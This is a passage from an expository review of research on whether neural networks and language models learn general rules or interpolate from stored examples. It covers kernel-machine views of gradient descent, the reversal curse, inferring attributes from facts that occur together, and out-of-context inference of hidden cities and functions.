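These findings refute the claim that networks succeed by staying inside the hull of their data. They don't show that networks learn rules, because a nearest-neighbour system also answers questions outside the hull, by copying the answer from the closest case. Chollet's description of a language model as a curve fit can mean that it blends similar cases, which is consistent with these findings.

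### Training as a comparison with past cases

The best-known argument that networks do weigh similar cases comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine compares a new case x with each training case xᵢ and adds up the results:

y = g(Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b)

The kernel K measures how similar two cases are, aᵢ is the weight of training case i, b is a constant, and g is an optional final function. For the file of Wikipedia text, exp(−d) served as the kernel.

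Domingos's argument starts from the fact that a network uses the same weights for every question. When gradient descent adjusts them to improve the answer about Marie, the answer about Raul also changes. How much it changes depends on how strongly the two answers respond to the same weights. Suppose a network has two weights, and small increases in them move the answer about Raul at rates of 3 and 1 and the answer about Marie at rates of 2 and 1. Multiplying the two rates for each weight and adding the products gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so training on Marie strongly affects the answer about Raul. For someone in Moscow with rates of −1 and 2, the result is −1, so training on that person pushes the answer about Raul slightly the other way.

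The list of rates for a case x is the gradient ∇y(x). Adding up these products over the whole of training gives what Domingos calls the path kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the trained network's answer is

y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here, b is the untrained network's answer, and aᵢ reflects how strongly the loss on case i influenced the weights. Domingos concludes that a deep network in effect "simply memorizes the data" and compares new questions with it. He thinks this explains why deep networks can fail on questions far from any training case, and he doubts that they discover new representations of data.

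The derivation has gaps. An ordinary kernel machine has fixed weights aᵢ after training, but in Domingos's formula they depend on the question x, as he acknowledges in a remark. If the weights can change with each question, almost any function fits the formula. For example, we could pick one training case, set its weight to the desired answer divided by K(x, xᵢ), and set the rest to zero. Domingos mentions a version with equal weights, but it moves the loss into the kernel, so similarity depends on the errors the network made on the training case as well as on the two cases being compared.

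Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out that the exact kernel machine is the rate at which the network's answer changes at each moment of training. They also extend the result to steps of finite size, with an error of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. In one of their experiments, with 10,000 steps of size 0.01, that sum is 1, so the theorem does not guarantee a close approximation. Developers also tend to use more elaborate versions of gradient descent, and Domingos leaves open whether the theorem covers them.

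Even an exact theorem would not settle whether networks learn rules, because training shapes the measure of similarity. Domingos notes that all the peaks of a sine wave are similar according to the path kernel, however far apart they are. Likewise, if a network had learned column addition, adjusting the weights that store "7 + 8 gives 5, carry 1" would affect its answers to both 47 + 38 and 6,017 + 2,028, so the path kernel would treat those sums as similar. The comparison with training cases would then describe the rule at work. Hahn and Chater's trick of measuring distance by whether a rule treats two cases alike has the same effect, except that with the path kernel, training might produce the measure.

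Courtois and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen. In a network whose last layer only takes a weighted sum, the gradient for a case includes everything that layer receives, so anything useful that the earlier layers have computed is available to the kernel. They trained a network to distinguish points on a circle from points in a disc at its centre. No straight line separates the two groups. A standard classifier failed when it used the points' coordinates but classified every point correctly when it used the network's gradients.

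They also found a network that learned a rule. Its task was to fill in a shape one row of pixels at a time, given only the marks where the row crosses the outline. The rule is to count the marks from the left and fill in a pixel if the count so far is odd. They gave the network a structure suited to this task and trained it on 10,000 rows of 128 pixels with 10 marks each, out of about 10^14 possible rows. Its error on rows with 20 marks was about 10^−7. Domingos says his result holds regardless of architecture. If so, this network learned the rule even though it is approximately a kernel machine.

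The success was fragile, though. Networks with fewer than eight channels never learned the rule unless Courtois and colleagues started them very close to it, and enlarging one of the filters also prevented learning. With extra layers, the network learned an approximation whose error grew from 0.0001 on rows with 4 marks to 0.01 on rows with 20. A standard image network that filled in whole shapes reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in training but failed on a more complicated one. Courtois and colleagues take such failures as support for Domingos's view that networks are limited to interpolation. It seems safer to conclude that gradient descent sometimes finds a rule and sometimes an approximation, and that we can't tell which from the kernel formula.

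### Learning a rule and storing the exceptions

Even a machine with a fixed measure of similarity can learn some rules. The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues, in which a fraction ε of the training labels are coin flips and the rest follow a hidden rule, shows how. For an example x made up of d numbers, the rule is

y = sign(w* · x / √d)

where w* is a hidden list of weights. The learner sees α examples for every dimension, or αd in total.

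Farné and colleagues measure two kinds of error. The memorisation error is the fraction of coin-flip examples for which the trained learner fails to return the training label. The generalisation error is the probability that it disagrees with the hidden rule on a new example. Someone who knew only the rule would have a generalisation error of 0 and a memorisation error of 1/2, since the rule agrees with a coin flip half the time. A lookup table that guesses on new examples would have the reverse.

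Training minimises the learner's loss on the examples plus a penalty on large weights, a method called regularisation. A number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is close to zero, the learner fits the training labels as closely as it can. A larger λ makes it fit a simpler overall pattern, even if some labels don't match it. In the case they plotted, Farné and colleagues found no value of λ that made both errors reasonably low for a learner that takes a single weighted sum of its inputs.

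Kernel machines can do better, and a simple kernel shows why. Let ρ be the overlap between two examples, which is 1 for an example compared with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated ones. The kernel is

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

With 10,000 dimensions, unrelated examples typically have an overlap of about 0.01 in size. The first term is therefore small for any one comparison, but thousands of comparisons add up to an estimate of the rule. The second term contains 0.01² = 0.0001, so it almost vanishes unless the input is an example the learner was trained on. It can therefore correct the label of that one example with almost no effect on the others.

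The best balance between the two terms depends on how many labels are random. If the learner minimises squared error, the best ratio is

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This gives a ratio of 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.83 when 20% are, so more exceptions require more of the second term. At this ratio, a learner with almost no penalty stores every exception and follows the rule as well as any of these kernels can with squared error. At a higher ratio, the learner can follow the rule equally well only with a penalty that makes it forget some exceptions. At a lower ratio, it can store every exception, but no penalty will make it follow the rule as well.

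With 10% random labels and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the kernel machine's lowest generalisation error using squared error was 20.8%. The theoretical minimum is 20.1%, achieved by an ideal learner that knows how the labels were produced but not which ones are random. The gap becomes relatively larger with a lot of data, because quadrupling the number of examples eventually halves the kernel machine's error but would cut the ideal learner's to a quarter. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any neural network could improve at the ideal learner's rate while remembering the randomly labelled examples.

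They also tried fixed kernels on photographs, where cats and dogs followed the rule and cars had random labels. Even with squared error, the kernel that generalised best was not the one that generalised best while storing nearly every label. Their deeper networks largely avoided this conflict, but the task may have made that easier, because cars stand out from cats and dogs in a way that irregular verbs don't stand out from regular ones.

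In the Rules-and-Facts model, the best kernel machine interpolates in the sense that it fits every training label and weights training cases by their similarity to the new one, but not in the sense of staying within the convex hull of its training examples. Nearly all new examples lie outside that hull, because the number of training examples grows only in proportion to the input dimension d. With enough data, the machine still follows the rule on these new examples as accurately as one likes. But the rule is very simple, and the result doesn't show how a similar machine would handle longer sums or a city it had never seen.

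### Compressed memories

The theory of compressed memorisation tries to apply these ideas to large language models. According to the theory, a transformer first learns easily learned regularities, such as grammar and common phrases, some of which are real rules. It then uses them to store a vast number of texts in a compressed and overlapping form. The gzip program can compress a mathematics textbook without understanding any mathematics, and a network might likewise store arguments that it couldn't have produced. When given a prompt, the network blends the many stored texts that resemble it in various ways, which strengthens the features they share and cancels out the accidental ones.

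The training text includes many programming tutorials that show a short list before and after sorting. A blend of these examples might sort a short list of small numbers correctly, even though the network has no procedure that works for every length. The theory therefore predicts that grammar will be reliable, while abilities like sorting will work with some prompt wordings and fail with others. The theory was developed around models of GPT-3's generation, so the failures that inspired it are weak evidence about today's systems.

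Patchy performance could also come from a model that follows a sound procedure but sometimes makes mistakes. If a model has a 10% chance of error at each step, it will complete a ten-step task correctly only about 35% of the time. With a 1% chance of error, it will succeed about 90% of the time. A model that sorts short lists but not long ones might therefore be interpolating between remembered examples, or following a sorting procedure but making too many errors.

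Another possible cause is too little capacity for all the training tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added new tasks to the training text of models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In experiments with simpler networks, a small network learned a little of a rare task whenever it appeared, but lost it as training on common tasks changed the same weights. The network had enough capacity for the rare task alone, so its failure doesn't show that such networks can only memorise.

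Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, tested more directly whether models first learn regularities or memorise examples. They invented a language of 60 words in six categories of ten, with two permitted orders of the categories. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits of information to specify a six-word sentence. A model that has learned only the grammar needs 20.9 bits, because the 2 × 10^6 grammatical sentences are equally likely. If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits for the sentences it trained on, it must have memorised something about them.

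Early in training, the loss on training and held-out sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits, so these small transformers learned the grammar first. Later, the largest model's loss fell further on training sentences but rose on held-out ones, as memorisation damaged its knowledge of the grammar. The smallest model's loss stayed close to 20.9 bits on both.

This contradicts the theory, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Morris and colleagues, that models memorise until they are full and only then generalise. On the theory of compressed memorisation, models also learn regularities first, which fits the early results. The later results fit less well, because on this theory the regularities make storage possible, so memorising shouldn't destroy them. But the damage appeared over up to a million training steps on a small set of sentences, whereas developers usually train large models on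 most of their text only a few times.

### Epicycles

Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, compares language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which tracked the planets by adding circles to circles and never arrived at the inverse-square law of gravity. He argues that there are more programs than patterns for them to produce, so a model that predicts text well may have found the wrong program. He also cites a theorem by Gold, by which, as he describes it, a learner that sees only correct examples and has a rich enough class of programs to choose from can't be guaranteed to find the one that produced them.

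Krishnan trained small transformers on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a fixed rule, and on combinations of simple waves. He presents the results as evidence that such models have trouble finding the underlying rules. He also cites a study in which models predicted planetary orbits by approximation, without learning the law behind them.

Gold's theorem, as Krishnan uses it, shows only that success can't be guaranteed. It would apply equally to a child who heard only correct sentences. His first point restates Goodman's problem, and the answer depends on which of the many possible programs training tends to find. Failures by a few small transformers are weak evidence about this, because the network of Courtois and colleagues found or missed its rule depending on its number of channels. Gray's small transformer, which recovered a missing piece of a rule, also contradicts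 any general claim that transformers only add epicycles.

Krishnan makes a narrower claim. He thinks next-word prediction succeeds because it has found the right way to generate text in many cases, and he expects the wrong programs to show up mainly in unusual ones. He also thinks a model that reasons in steps can sometimes detect and correct a bad pattern. An astronomer can match any recorded orbit by adding enough circles, so a better fit to those orbits is no evidence of having found the law. Predicting the orbit of a planet that nobody has tracked before would be a better test.

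## Inferring attributes from facts that occur together

If Raul is a real person, he makes a poor test case, because nobody can search all of a large model's training text for a sentence about his French. Researchers therefore invent people or whole worlds and decide which facts a model will see. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, from scratch on facts about an invented world and held back some of the conclusions that followed from them. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 and its successors predict each token only from the text before it.

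### Six rules in an artificial world

Kassner and colleagues wrote a separate training text for each of six rules. Each fact linked an entity to another entity or to an attribute, and all the words were meaningless strings. In English, a fact might be "leopards are faster than sheep". In the text for the symmetry rule, half of the relations worked in both directions, like "married", and the other half linked entities at random. Kassner and colleagues kept a tenth of the implied facts out of the training text and tested whether BERT could complete them.

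| Rule | Example in English | Precision on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Birds can fly, so birds are able to fly | 98.3% |
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.4% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2% |
| Implication | Dogs are mammals, so dogs have hair | 80.5% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5% |
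| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep, and sheep than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01% |

BERT seems to have learned four of the six rules, but the score for symmetry is misleading. Kassner and colleagues took facts of the form "A r B", where r was one of the random relations, and asked BERT to complete "B r". It answered "A" in close to 100% of cases, so it had learned to treat every relation as symmetric. The original test could not reveal this because all its held-out facts used symmetric relations, so reversing every fact earned the same score as reversing only the symmetric ones.

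This mistake is understandable, since nothing in the training text contradicted it. Kassner and colleagues therefore added relations that behave like "is the mother of", with many pairs of facts such as "A r B" and "B r C", but never "B r A". BERT memorised the new facts but recognised only 14.85% of the held-out ones as non-symmetric and reversed the rest, so the counterexamples didn't teach it when the rule doesn't apply. Adding similar evidence for inversion cut precision from 87% to 17%, which means BERT mostly stopped applying that rule correctly.

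Lookup can't produce these errors, because the training text contained no reversed versions of those facts. Like a child saying "goed", they are evidence that the learner has learned something general. In this case, the model learned to swap the two entities without any condition on when to do so.

The result for negation has a similar flaw. Precision rose from 21% to 91% when Kassner and colleagues reduced the number of attributes from 1,000 to 125, which left fewer pairs of opposites to learn. They then tested attributes that had no opposite. In 38% of these cases, BERT tended to predict the same attribute with and without "not". It had learned which words go together as opposites but had no general grasp of "not". Precision on composition also improved, reaching 76%, when they gave the training text more structure by putting the entities into groups of ten that behaved alike. Later researchers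 have studied composition in much more detail.

They also tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, after training on ordinary text. For "is the opposite of", the models gave 179 answers that respected symmetry and 71 that did not. But the models also gave many of the same words for "is the same as", as in "high is the same as low", so they seem to have been associating words that often appear together. When comparing the sizes of countries, the models gave contradictory answers more often than not, for example that Russia is smaller than Brazil and Brazil is smaller than Russia.

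### Facts that work in one direction

Models that predict the next token make the opposite mistake. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name.

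For other invented people, the training text gave the name first and the description second. When the model was later given the description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one, so training had left no detectable trace of the reversed fact. Berglund and colleagues tried models of different sizes, thirty paraphrases of each fact, and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped. Language models can, however, reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

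A weaker version of this pattern appears with real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This result is less conclusive because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Most text about Tom Cruise's mother probably starts from Tom Cruise, which could explain the gap, but the model may also have learned to avoid revealing information about private individuals.

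The reversal curse depends a lot on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, against 0% for Llama, which predicts the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. The researchers also explain that more text alone doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so even the whole internet may state them in only one order.

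The reversal curse is evidence against the view that models draw conclusions from the facts they learn. The training sentence guarantees that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", while living in Paris only makes it probable that Raul speaks French. If a model reasoned from its stored facts, we would expect it to draw the certain conclusion at least as easily as the probable one. Berglund and colleagues caution that a model learns to predict what people write, so it could have inferred a fact without stating it. But people often write the same fact in both orders, so a good predictor should have raised the probability of the reversed sentence too.

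### Cities with languages, countries with code

Huang and colleagues tested whether five models, each with about 7 to 9 billion weights, would draw the probable conclusion. They made up names and divided the people among five cities, each paired with a language. The fine-tuning data included everyone's city but the languages of only 20% of the people. The models then had to predict the languages of the other 80%.

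Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four arbitrary pairings. One gave each city the wrong language, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. The others paired countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with kinds of music. For each held-out name, they ranked ten candidates (the five cities and the five languages, for example) by the probability the model gave them. The correct answer scored 0 if it came first, 1 if second, and so on. A model that ranked the five candidates of the right type first, but in random order, would average 2.0.

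| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models extended the real pairing to new people almost perfectly. They probably knew from pre-training which language people speak in each city, so this doesn't show that they learned the pairing from the 20%. The arbitrary pairings are a better test of learning from the fine-tuning text. In 17 of these 20 cases, the mean rank is better than 2.0. Gemma's mean rank of 0.19 for programming languages means that it put the right one first for at least 81% of the names, since every miss has a rank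 of at least 1. Huang and colleagues report that a handful of training names for each pairing, for example four, was enough.

They conclude that a single process produces both correct generalisation and the arbitrary links, which they call hallucination. The results support this for most of the models, but the models linked some facts more easily than others. Qwen did worse than guessing on two pairings, although its results there varied a lot between runs. Every model did worse when the pairing contradicted what it had already learned about cities than it did with the real languages.

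### How one person's language spreads to others

To explain why so few examples are enough, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single layer. It receives a name and a relation, such as "Raul" and "speaks", and calculates a score for every possible answer a. If attention always gives the name and the relation the same weight, the score is

score(a) = W(a, name) + W(a, relation)

W is a table of weights with a row for each answer and a column for each name and each relation. The column for "speaks" can raise all the languages above all the cities, but it is the same for everyone, so only Raul's own column can rank French above Japanese for him. Training on "Raul lives in Paris" requires a high weight in the Paris row of his column, but no training sentence requires any particular weight in the French row.

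A transformer stores the table W as two matrices, called the output and value matrices, and multiplies them to get W. Huang and colleagues compared this factorised model with one that stores W directly. Both can represent the same tables, so they differ only in which table gradient descent tends to find.

Many tables give the right answer to every training question, but they differ in size relative to their margins. A margin is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds a wrong answer's. Among the tables with a margin of at least 1 on every training question, the single-table model tends towards the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The factorised model tends towards a table with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. These values measure the strengths of the separate patterns that make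 up the table, so if all the columns repeat one pattern, only one singular value is above zero.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose four people live in Paris, and the training text gives the language only for Marie. We can set every cell that the training text requires to 1 and call the others x:

| | Marie | Raul | Hugo | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x | x | x |

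The sum of the squared entries is 5 + 3x², which is smallest when x = 0. A model that minimises the Frobenius norm therefore leaves the unknown cells empty. For this table, with x between 0 and 1, the square of the nuclear norm works out as

5 + 3x² + 2√3(1 − x)

This is smallest when x = 1/√3, or about 0.58:

| Value of x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.91 |
| 0.58 | 2.45 | 2.73 |
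| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

When x = 0, Marie's column differs from the others, so accounting for it takes a strong second pattern. Raising x makes the columns more alike and weakens that pattern. Larger entries are also penalized, so the best value is below 1. Film recommendation software can fill gaps in a table of ratings in much the same way, by assuming that a few patterns of taste account for most viewers.

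Huang and colleagues proved a theorem that covers many cities at once. Let m_train be the number of people in each city whose language is in the training text, and m_test the number whose language is missing. In the table with the smallest nuclear norm, the margin for each missing language is

margin ≥ min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

With one training name and three test names, this is √(1/3), or about 0.58, as in the small example. In the single-table model, the margin over the other languages is exactly 0, so French ties with Japanese. Huang and colleagues also trained both models on 80 names and 20 cities, with one training name and three test names per city. Both learned all the training facts, but only the factorised model got the missing languages right.

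Even with one training name for every 99 test names, the guaranteed margin is about 0.1, which puts the right answer first. This explains why so few examples can be enough. The formula also doesn't depend on what the rows mean, so the arithmetic is the same if we replace French with Java.

The proof shows that training leads the factorised model towards a point that meets the standard conditions for a minimum, but Huang and colleagues only conjecture that this point is the true minimum. The theorem also assumes that attention stays fixed. The five large models have many layers and much prior knowledge, so the theorem plausibly explains them but does not establish that they work this way.

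If the account is right, training has already put French into Raul's column, and when a user asks what he speaks, the model just reads it out without reasoning about him. This differs from lookup because no training sentence mentions Raul's French. It also differs from inference as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe it, because the model never combines a fact about Raul with a general statement about Paris.

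The same table helps explain the reversal curse. "Raul lives in Paris" changes a cell in Raul's column. The answer to "Who lives in Paris?" depends on a different cell, in the column for Paris and the row for Raul. The training sentence doesn't affect that cell, and filling it in would only increase the norm.

### What pre-training adds

This mechanism can't help with Karim. If the training text doesn't state the language of anyone linked to Osaka, m_train is 0 and the theorem guarantees no margin. But a pretrained model has already learned a lot about Osaka, and it may be able to use that information.

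Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned models on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". Unlike Huang and colleagues, they included no examples of the languages these people spoke. The models could still answer "Japanese" when asked about the language of John Doe's city. One of the models, OLMo-7B, also ranked the unstated consequences of the new facts higher as it learned those facts.

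Feng and colleagues propose that three groups of network components work together. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components process the question and pass on a representation of John Doe, which makes the informative components produce "Tokyo". Downstream components then use knowledge from pre-training to turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

To find the informative components, they measure how much the right answer gains when one component gets its fine-tuned weights and the rest of the network keeps its old ones. To find the downstream components, they give a component the input it would receive in the fine-tuned network and leave its own weights alone. If the right answer becomes more likely, that component must be making use of the new fact. (In practice, they estimate these effects with a faster approximation.)

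They found that the network stores new facts in both early and late layers, and that where it stores them affects which conclusions it can draw. When they fine-tuned only the early layers, the model could learn John Doe's city and infer the language spoken there. But it did not generalise when the new fact was the second step of the inference, such as when it learned that John Doe is mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. Fine-tuning only the late layers had the opposite effect. A network may therefore store a fact where it can use it for only some inferences, whereas a person can usually use a fact at any point in an argument.

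Feng and colleagues also suggest how pre-training could create this arrangement. Suppose the model has learned that a woman lives in Tokyo, and the training text later mentions that she speaks Japanese. Any structure that retrieves the first fact and converts it into the second will reduce the loss, so gradient descent strengthens it. If the sentence about her language comes first, there is no stored fact to retrieve, so the theory predicts that order matters. Feng and colleagues confirmed this in OLMo-7B and three similar models, which failed to draw the conclusions when a further round of training presented all the implications before all the facts.

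Co-occurrence alone does not explain this result, because a count of which facts occur together would be the same in either order. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues added and subtracted weights to transfer a newly learned structure into a model, which then predicted counterfactual implications. They transferred a way of using facts, separate from the facts themselves. This is closer to having a rule than anything in the one-layer transformer. But it still depends on a stored link from Tokyo to Japanese, and a chain of two associations would also fit these results.

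### Facts that a model can recall but not build on

A language model cannot always use a fact it has memorised. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had memorised the biographies with more than 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact, but got almost none of the test questions right. They did better when the biographies described each person in several ways.

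*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation using a simplified network. In this model, pre-training ties each fact to the phrasings in which it appeared, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning on questions then teaches the network to activate those phrasings whenever it sees the question format. Fine-tuning doesn't have to repeat every fact, but it has to cover enough of the phrasings. For example, if there are 1,000 phrasings and each fact appeared in five of them, 100 fine-tuning questions can cover at most 500 of them. Facts tied only to the other phrasings remain in the weights, but the network may not recall them when asked.

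These studies are about recalling a fact to answer a new kind of question. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) ask which facts help a model learn something new. They call a fact active if it helps in this way and inert if the model can only recall it. A fact may be inert for one task and active for another.

Their method starts from something a model already knows, such as which continent each place is on. They assign each continent an arbitrary animal, say a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tune the model on sentences about an imaginary novel in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab and the emblem of Tokyo shows a zebra, without mentioning continents. Finally, they ask about places they left out of the fine-tuning, such as Munich. To answer "crab" reliably for such places, the model must have learned that the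 animal depends on the continent.

Mehri and Schütze did this with 70 relations and 11 models of between 2 and 27 billion weights. Every model learned the fine-tuning cases perfectly, but its success on new cases varied between relations. To explain the variation, they measured how easily they could read the original answers from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. They reduced the model's representation of each place to 16 numbers and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each continent by a weighted sum of those numbers. They tested the probe only on places they had not used to train it.

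The probe's accuracy strongly predicted which relations would generalise, with correlations across relations of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. Recall of the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers and fine-tuning cases, and how often the places or other subjects occur in a large sample of text. Using other kinds of labels instead of animals made almost no difference in the one model they checked.

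The models succeeded more consistently where a simple weighted sum could already separate the answers. If they had solved this task as a person might, by recalling that Munich is in Europe and then applying the rule that European places get a crab, one would expect them to succeed wherever their recall was good. Their errors also matched the probe's guesses more often than the models' own recall. When a model gave a wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze worked out which continent it stood for. The probe's top three guesses accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers. The model's own top three answers about the original fact accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

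These results favour interpolation over two-step reasoning, if similarity means similarity in the features learned in pre-training. But Mehri and Schütze measured how readable the facts were without varying it, so something else could have caused both the readability and the generalisation. Most errors also matched neither the probe's guesses nor the model's own.

### Would a person do better with the same data?

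Huang and colleagues' models generalized a regularity from a few people to others, which is induction in the ordinary sense. The main objection is that they did this for Java as well as for French, but it isn't obvious what other conclusion the fine-tuning text supported.

Suppose the text gives the programming languages of four people in each of five countries, and the four people in each country all use the same language, out of five possible languages. If country made no difference and the languages were equally common, the chance of this in one country would be (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. The chance of it in all five would be about 1 in 30 billion. A statistician who had only these records would also predict that the next person uses the same language as the others from their country. That prediction would be right for the held-out people, because Huang and colleagues gave them the same pairings,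 and would be a hallucination only if someone applied it to the real world.

A person would know more than the records contain. People in a city tend to share a spoken language but not a programming language, so we can infer more about the next Parisian from one French speaker than from one Java programmer. If all four people in a sample programmed in Java, a sensible person might suspect that they worked for the same company. Such background knowledge also justifies some conclusions that the text never states. Mehri and Schütze give the example of Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. They think a model should assume that French is her native language, and they question the common view that a model should never go beyond what its training text states or entails.

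The models' difficulty with wrong languages shows that they use background knowledge about particular cities, but not that they have learned which kinds of fact depend on where a person lives. To test for this general knowledge, researchers could invent both the cities and the languages, and describe the languages as spoken languages in one version and programming languages in the other. A model with the general knowledge should need fewer examples to extend the pairing of cities and languages in the spoken-language version.

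Exceptions also matter, because on Pietsch's account induction works by observing what changes when circumstances vary. The fine-tuning text never paired a country with a second programming language, so a model could not learn from it that the link was unreliable. Kassner and colleagues did provide evidence against symmetry, but BERT mostly failed to use it. They suspect that people would do better because most English verbs describe relations that go one way, so people assume that a new relation does too. However, they did not test people, and they note that BERT might have done better with a much larger training text.

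In another experiment, Kassner and colleagues found that regularities can interfere even with learning facts stated in the training text. A scaled-down BERT perfectly memorised facts that fitted a general pattern, such as "sparrows can fly" among many similar facts about birds, but got only about 80% of the exceptions right. When they included each exception ten times in the training text, the model learned all of them, but its accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90%. A model with limited capacity might therefore still answer "French" if its training text mentions only once that Ana speaks Spanish.

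## Inferring a hidden rule from examples and stating it

The pattern was visible in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning text, since some of the invented people had both a city and a language. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thousands of clues, none of which gave the answer away by itself, and then asked the models for the answer. They call the ability to infer it inductive out-of-context reasoning, since the model has to combine many separate observations from training. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

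| Task | Hidden information | Typical training example | Typical question afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What function does f compute? |
| Mixture of Functions | The output is either x − 1 or 3x | −9 gives −10 | Which functions could have produced the outputs? |
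| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | One flip, heads | How likely is heads? |
| Parity Learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? |

### Five hidden cities

The hidden cities in the Locations task were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each training example gave a city's code name and either its distance from another place or the compass direction between them. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney puts City 50337 somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance leaves only the points where two circles cross, and a third usually picks out one of them. In practice, a learner needs more clues, because Treutlein and colleagues added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result.

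The researchers compared each hidden city with 500 known ones by both distance and direction, and worded each question in five ways, which gave 5,000 examples per hidden city. Another 45 per city compared the hidden cities with one another or with themselves, for a total of 5,045 per city and 25,225 across all five. The researchers left out every known city within 2,000 km of the hidden one, since a model could otherwise name a neighbour.

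When asked which city a code stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. When asked to pick a common food of the hidden city from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. No training example mentioned food, so the model had to infer the country from the code and the dish from the country. GPT-4 did much better on such questions.

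However, the hidden cities had to be famous. When Treutlein and colleagues tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the clues included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could tell Paris from London but not reliably from a small French city. A Bayesian learner of the kind Tenenbaum describes would also favor famous cities at first, but precise distances to nearby towns should soon outweigh that preference. The instructions in every example also told the models that the codes stood for real cities, so GPT-3.5 seems to have been choosing among places it already knew, with a strong bias towards the best-known ones.

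### Nineteen hidden functions

In the Functions task, Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 19 functions, each with a random six-letter name such as "kwoats". The functions included x + 14, −x, 3x + 2, division by 3 (rounded down), and a test for even numbers. Each basic training example gave the output of one function for one whole number between −99 and 98.

There are only 198 such numbers, and the model saw each input of each function about 13 times. It could therefore have predicted outputs in this range by lookup. A test with fresh prompts from the same range doesn't rule this out, because only the wording of the question would be new.

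A correct definition is better evidence that the model learned a rule than a correct output is. No training example asked for a definition, so the model had no stored definition to return and no answers to similar questions to copy or blend. A definition also covers every whole number, whereas a correct output for 20 might come from a table or from averaging the outputs for 19 and 21. When asked what a function computed, GPT-3.5 gave correct Python code at least some of the time for most of the simple functions, and in about 65% of its answers for x − 1.

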